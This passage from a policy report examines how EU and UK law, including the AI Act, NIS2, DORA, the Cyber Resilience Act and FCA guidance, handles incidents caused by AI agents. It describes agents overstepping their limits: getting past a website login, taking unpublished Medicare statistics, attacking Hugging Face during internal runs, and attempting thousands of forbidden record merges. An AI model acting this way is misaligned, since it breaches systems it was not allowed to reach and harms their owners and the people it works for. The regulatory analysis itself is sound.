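The model company may never learn that its model did not follow the tax-number rule, even though it is best placed to correct the behaviour for every customer. If the agent had been high-risk, Article 26 would eventually have required a deployer to tell the provider about a serious incident. Without that classification, the bank has no general duty to tell the model company, which has to rely on the bank's goodwill or the contract.

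An outside organisation whose system the agent reached might not be told about the incident either. Suppose the agent had gone on to a housing association's website and got past a login to check an address. The bank would have to consider telling its supervisor, the data protection authority and the people affected. But none of the reporting articles in the first table requires it to tell the housing association as the owner of the website, and the bank has no contract with the association that could require it.

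These laws might not have required either Services Australia or the agent's developer to report the Medicare breach. NIS2 covers central government bodies but requires them to report only significant incidents, and Services Australia rated this one "low". The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption to critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental-rights law. An agent taking unpublished aggregate statistics may not count as one. Australia, by contrast, is considering rules that would cover misaligned behaviour itself.

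The model duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. A developer could argue that the duties don't cover such a model until it is placed on the market, although the Commission might answer that they cover a model's whole development if the developer later places it on the market.

The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves it unclear whether a software maker must report a flaw that an agent has exploited when nobody intended harm. The Act requires a report if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw. A cautious software maker would report it anyway, since a criminal could use the same flaw the next day.

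### Proposed changes to reporting

To simplify reporting, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that organisations use one EU-wide platform to report incidents under several laws, including GDPR, NIS2 and DORA (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*). The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the AI law that passed in July.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on that bill on 21 October 2026. They would replace the single platform with an entry point in each country, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Organisations would have to report only personal data breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White notes in *EU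 member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the 72-hour deadline remains law.

At the Dutch bank, the change would move the data protection deadline from Friday morning to Saturday morning. The higher threshold matters more, because if the agent had only swapped a few customers' old and new addresses, the bank might have to report that under current law but not under the Council's text.

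A shared entry point could still leave authorities better informed. If the bank and its software supplier both reported the merges through the same national system, officials could compare the two accounts. That would give them some of the material for a joint assessment, but only after the damage was done, and neither company would have to assess anything more beforehand.

### What the FCA found

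On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a page with examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. The examples come from supervision, discussions with industry and the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test products with the regulator's support. They cover AI that firms build, buy, receive inside another product or let staff use to make decisions. They include 20 short case studies, according to *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

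Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. The findings are a collection of good and bad examples, so they don't show how common each failing is. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a separate survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part.

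The FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their agents to monitor and manage them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). An inventory is most useful if each entry names the agent's owner and lists its access and controls. At the Dutch bank, the entry might name the head of customer records, identify the login, and record that the software refuses more than 50 merges a day without approval. This limit would have kept the damage to 50 pairs, and an auditor could test it in a few minutes.

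Several of the weaknesses resemble those in the earlier incidents. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems. Others accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them. One firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the supplier retired the model.

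The FCA also warns against relying too much on human review. If a reviewer keeps catching the same mistake, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses the model, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Senior managers don't need to be technical experts, but they need to understand the risks well enough to challenge the people who run the system. The FCA also suggests contracts that give firms notice of changes to a supplier's model.

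#### No new requirements, but possible penalties

The October examples don't create new requirements, but the FCA can still penalise a firm for breaking existing rules. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to pursue good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. Ignoring an example isn't a breach in itself, but a manager whose agent causes harm may find it hard to explain why they ignored a published warning about the same weakness.

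The FCA was more explicit about agents on 24 November, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, bans on individuals and prosecution among the possible sanctions for breaking existing rules. Firms remain responsible for agents they buy from suppliers.

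The November guidance also covers other people's agents that reach a firm's systems. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments from it. Few of the documents covered so far make one organisation responsible for both its own agents and the systems that outside agents reach. A bank that has to decide which outside agents to trust might also think harder about what its own agents do on other companies' websites.

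The position on near misses is less settled. In an October speech, FCA official Jessica Rusu said that incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A British bank might therefore be expected to report an attempt like the one at the Dutch bank even if its software had refused all 3,000 merges. But firms will want to know what counts as a near miss. A firm shouldn't file 365 reports a year because an agent asks for a forbidden record once a day, but it probably should file one if an agent suddenly tries 3,000 times.

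### Whether existing law is enough

FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator isn't asking for new powers over AI for now. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July, predicts that financial services will move towards continuous, delegated activity. According to Freshfields (2026), the review recognises that this shift will strain several existing regimes but recommends adapting them gradually.

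The case for relying on existing law is strongest in banking, where supervisors, reporting systems and penalties are already in place. A duty to keep payments running applies whether an agent, an employee or a faulty cable interrupts them, and it doesn't go out of date when a new model comes out. A special law for agents might also lead to disputes about whether a particular product is an agent, delaying help for customers whose records it merged.

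Taken together, existing EU rules also seem to let supervisors ask for a joint assessment of an agent and the systems it can reach. DORA requires banks to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and lists end-to-end testing among the methods. The largest banks must also commission realistic attacks on their live systems, normally every three years, and these can include suppliers. A supervisor could therefore ask the Dutch bank to run its actual agent on a faithful copy of the records software, give it some ambiguous duplicates, and count both the merges the agent attempted and those the software blocked.

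But none of these laws clearly requires that test. The bank could test the agent and the records software separately, and both might pass. The model company could complete its own evaluation without knowing about the bank. Each organisation would have followed a sensible reading of its duties, but nobody would have tested the agent and the records software together, which is the combination that failed.

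The laws also mostly protect an organisation or product from outsiders. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to resist attempts to manipulate it, which helps against prompt injection, but it doesn't require an assessment of how well the systems that the agent can reach would resist the agent. The Cyber Resilience Act is a partial exception because, from December 2027, it requires products to minimise their harm to the availability of services on other devices and networks. That could cover an agent product that floods a small website with requests, but not one that copies the site's data without disrupting it.

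British supervision leaves a similar gap, though it is less tied to particular articles. A table by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists five bodies, each with a different mandate, that have produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months. The FCA's September observations on frontier AI and cyber resilience came closer to considering AI and system security together. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA suggested that senior leaders may need to understand better how frontier AI affects lists of known flaws, repairs and dependence on suppliers. A bank could see which agents can reach which weak systems by comparing its inventory of agents with its list of unfixed flaws, but the FCA hasn't required this comparison.

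For regulated financial firms, guidance is probably a better first step than a new law. It would make the combined test an expected part of existing risk assessments. It would cost less, and supervisors could start asking for results within months. The guidance should also require firms to count refused attempts, because DORA's reporting thresholds depend mainly on damage.

Guidance for banks would do little for the owners of websites that an agent only visits, such as the housing association. It would help these owners if any deployer had to tell them promptly when its agent got into their systems without permission. This duty would also need to cover developers' internal runs, since those produced the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

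Many businesses fall outside most of these rules. The furniture shop, for example, isn't a bank or in one of NIS2's sectors, and changing delivery addresses isn't a high-risk use. If the shop were in the EU, GDPR would require it to protect its customers' data and report some breaches, but it could otherwise connect an agent to its stock system, its courier and the open internet without assessing any of them.
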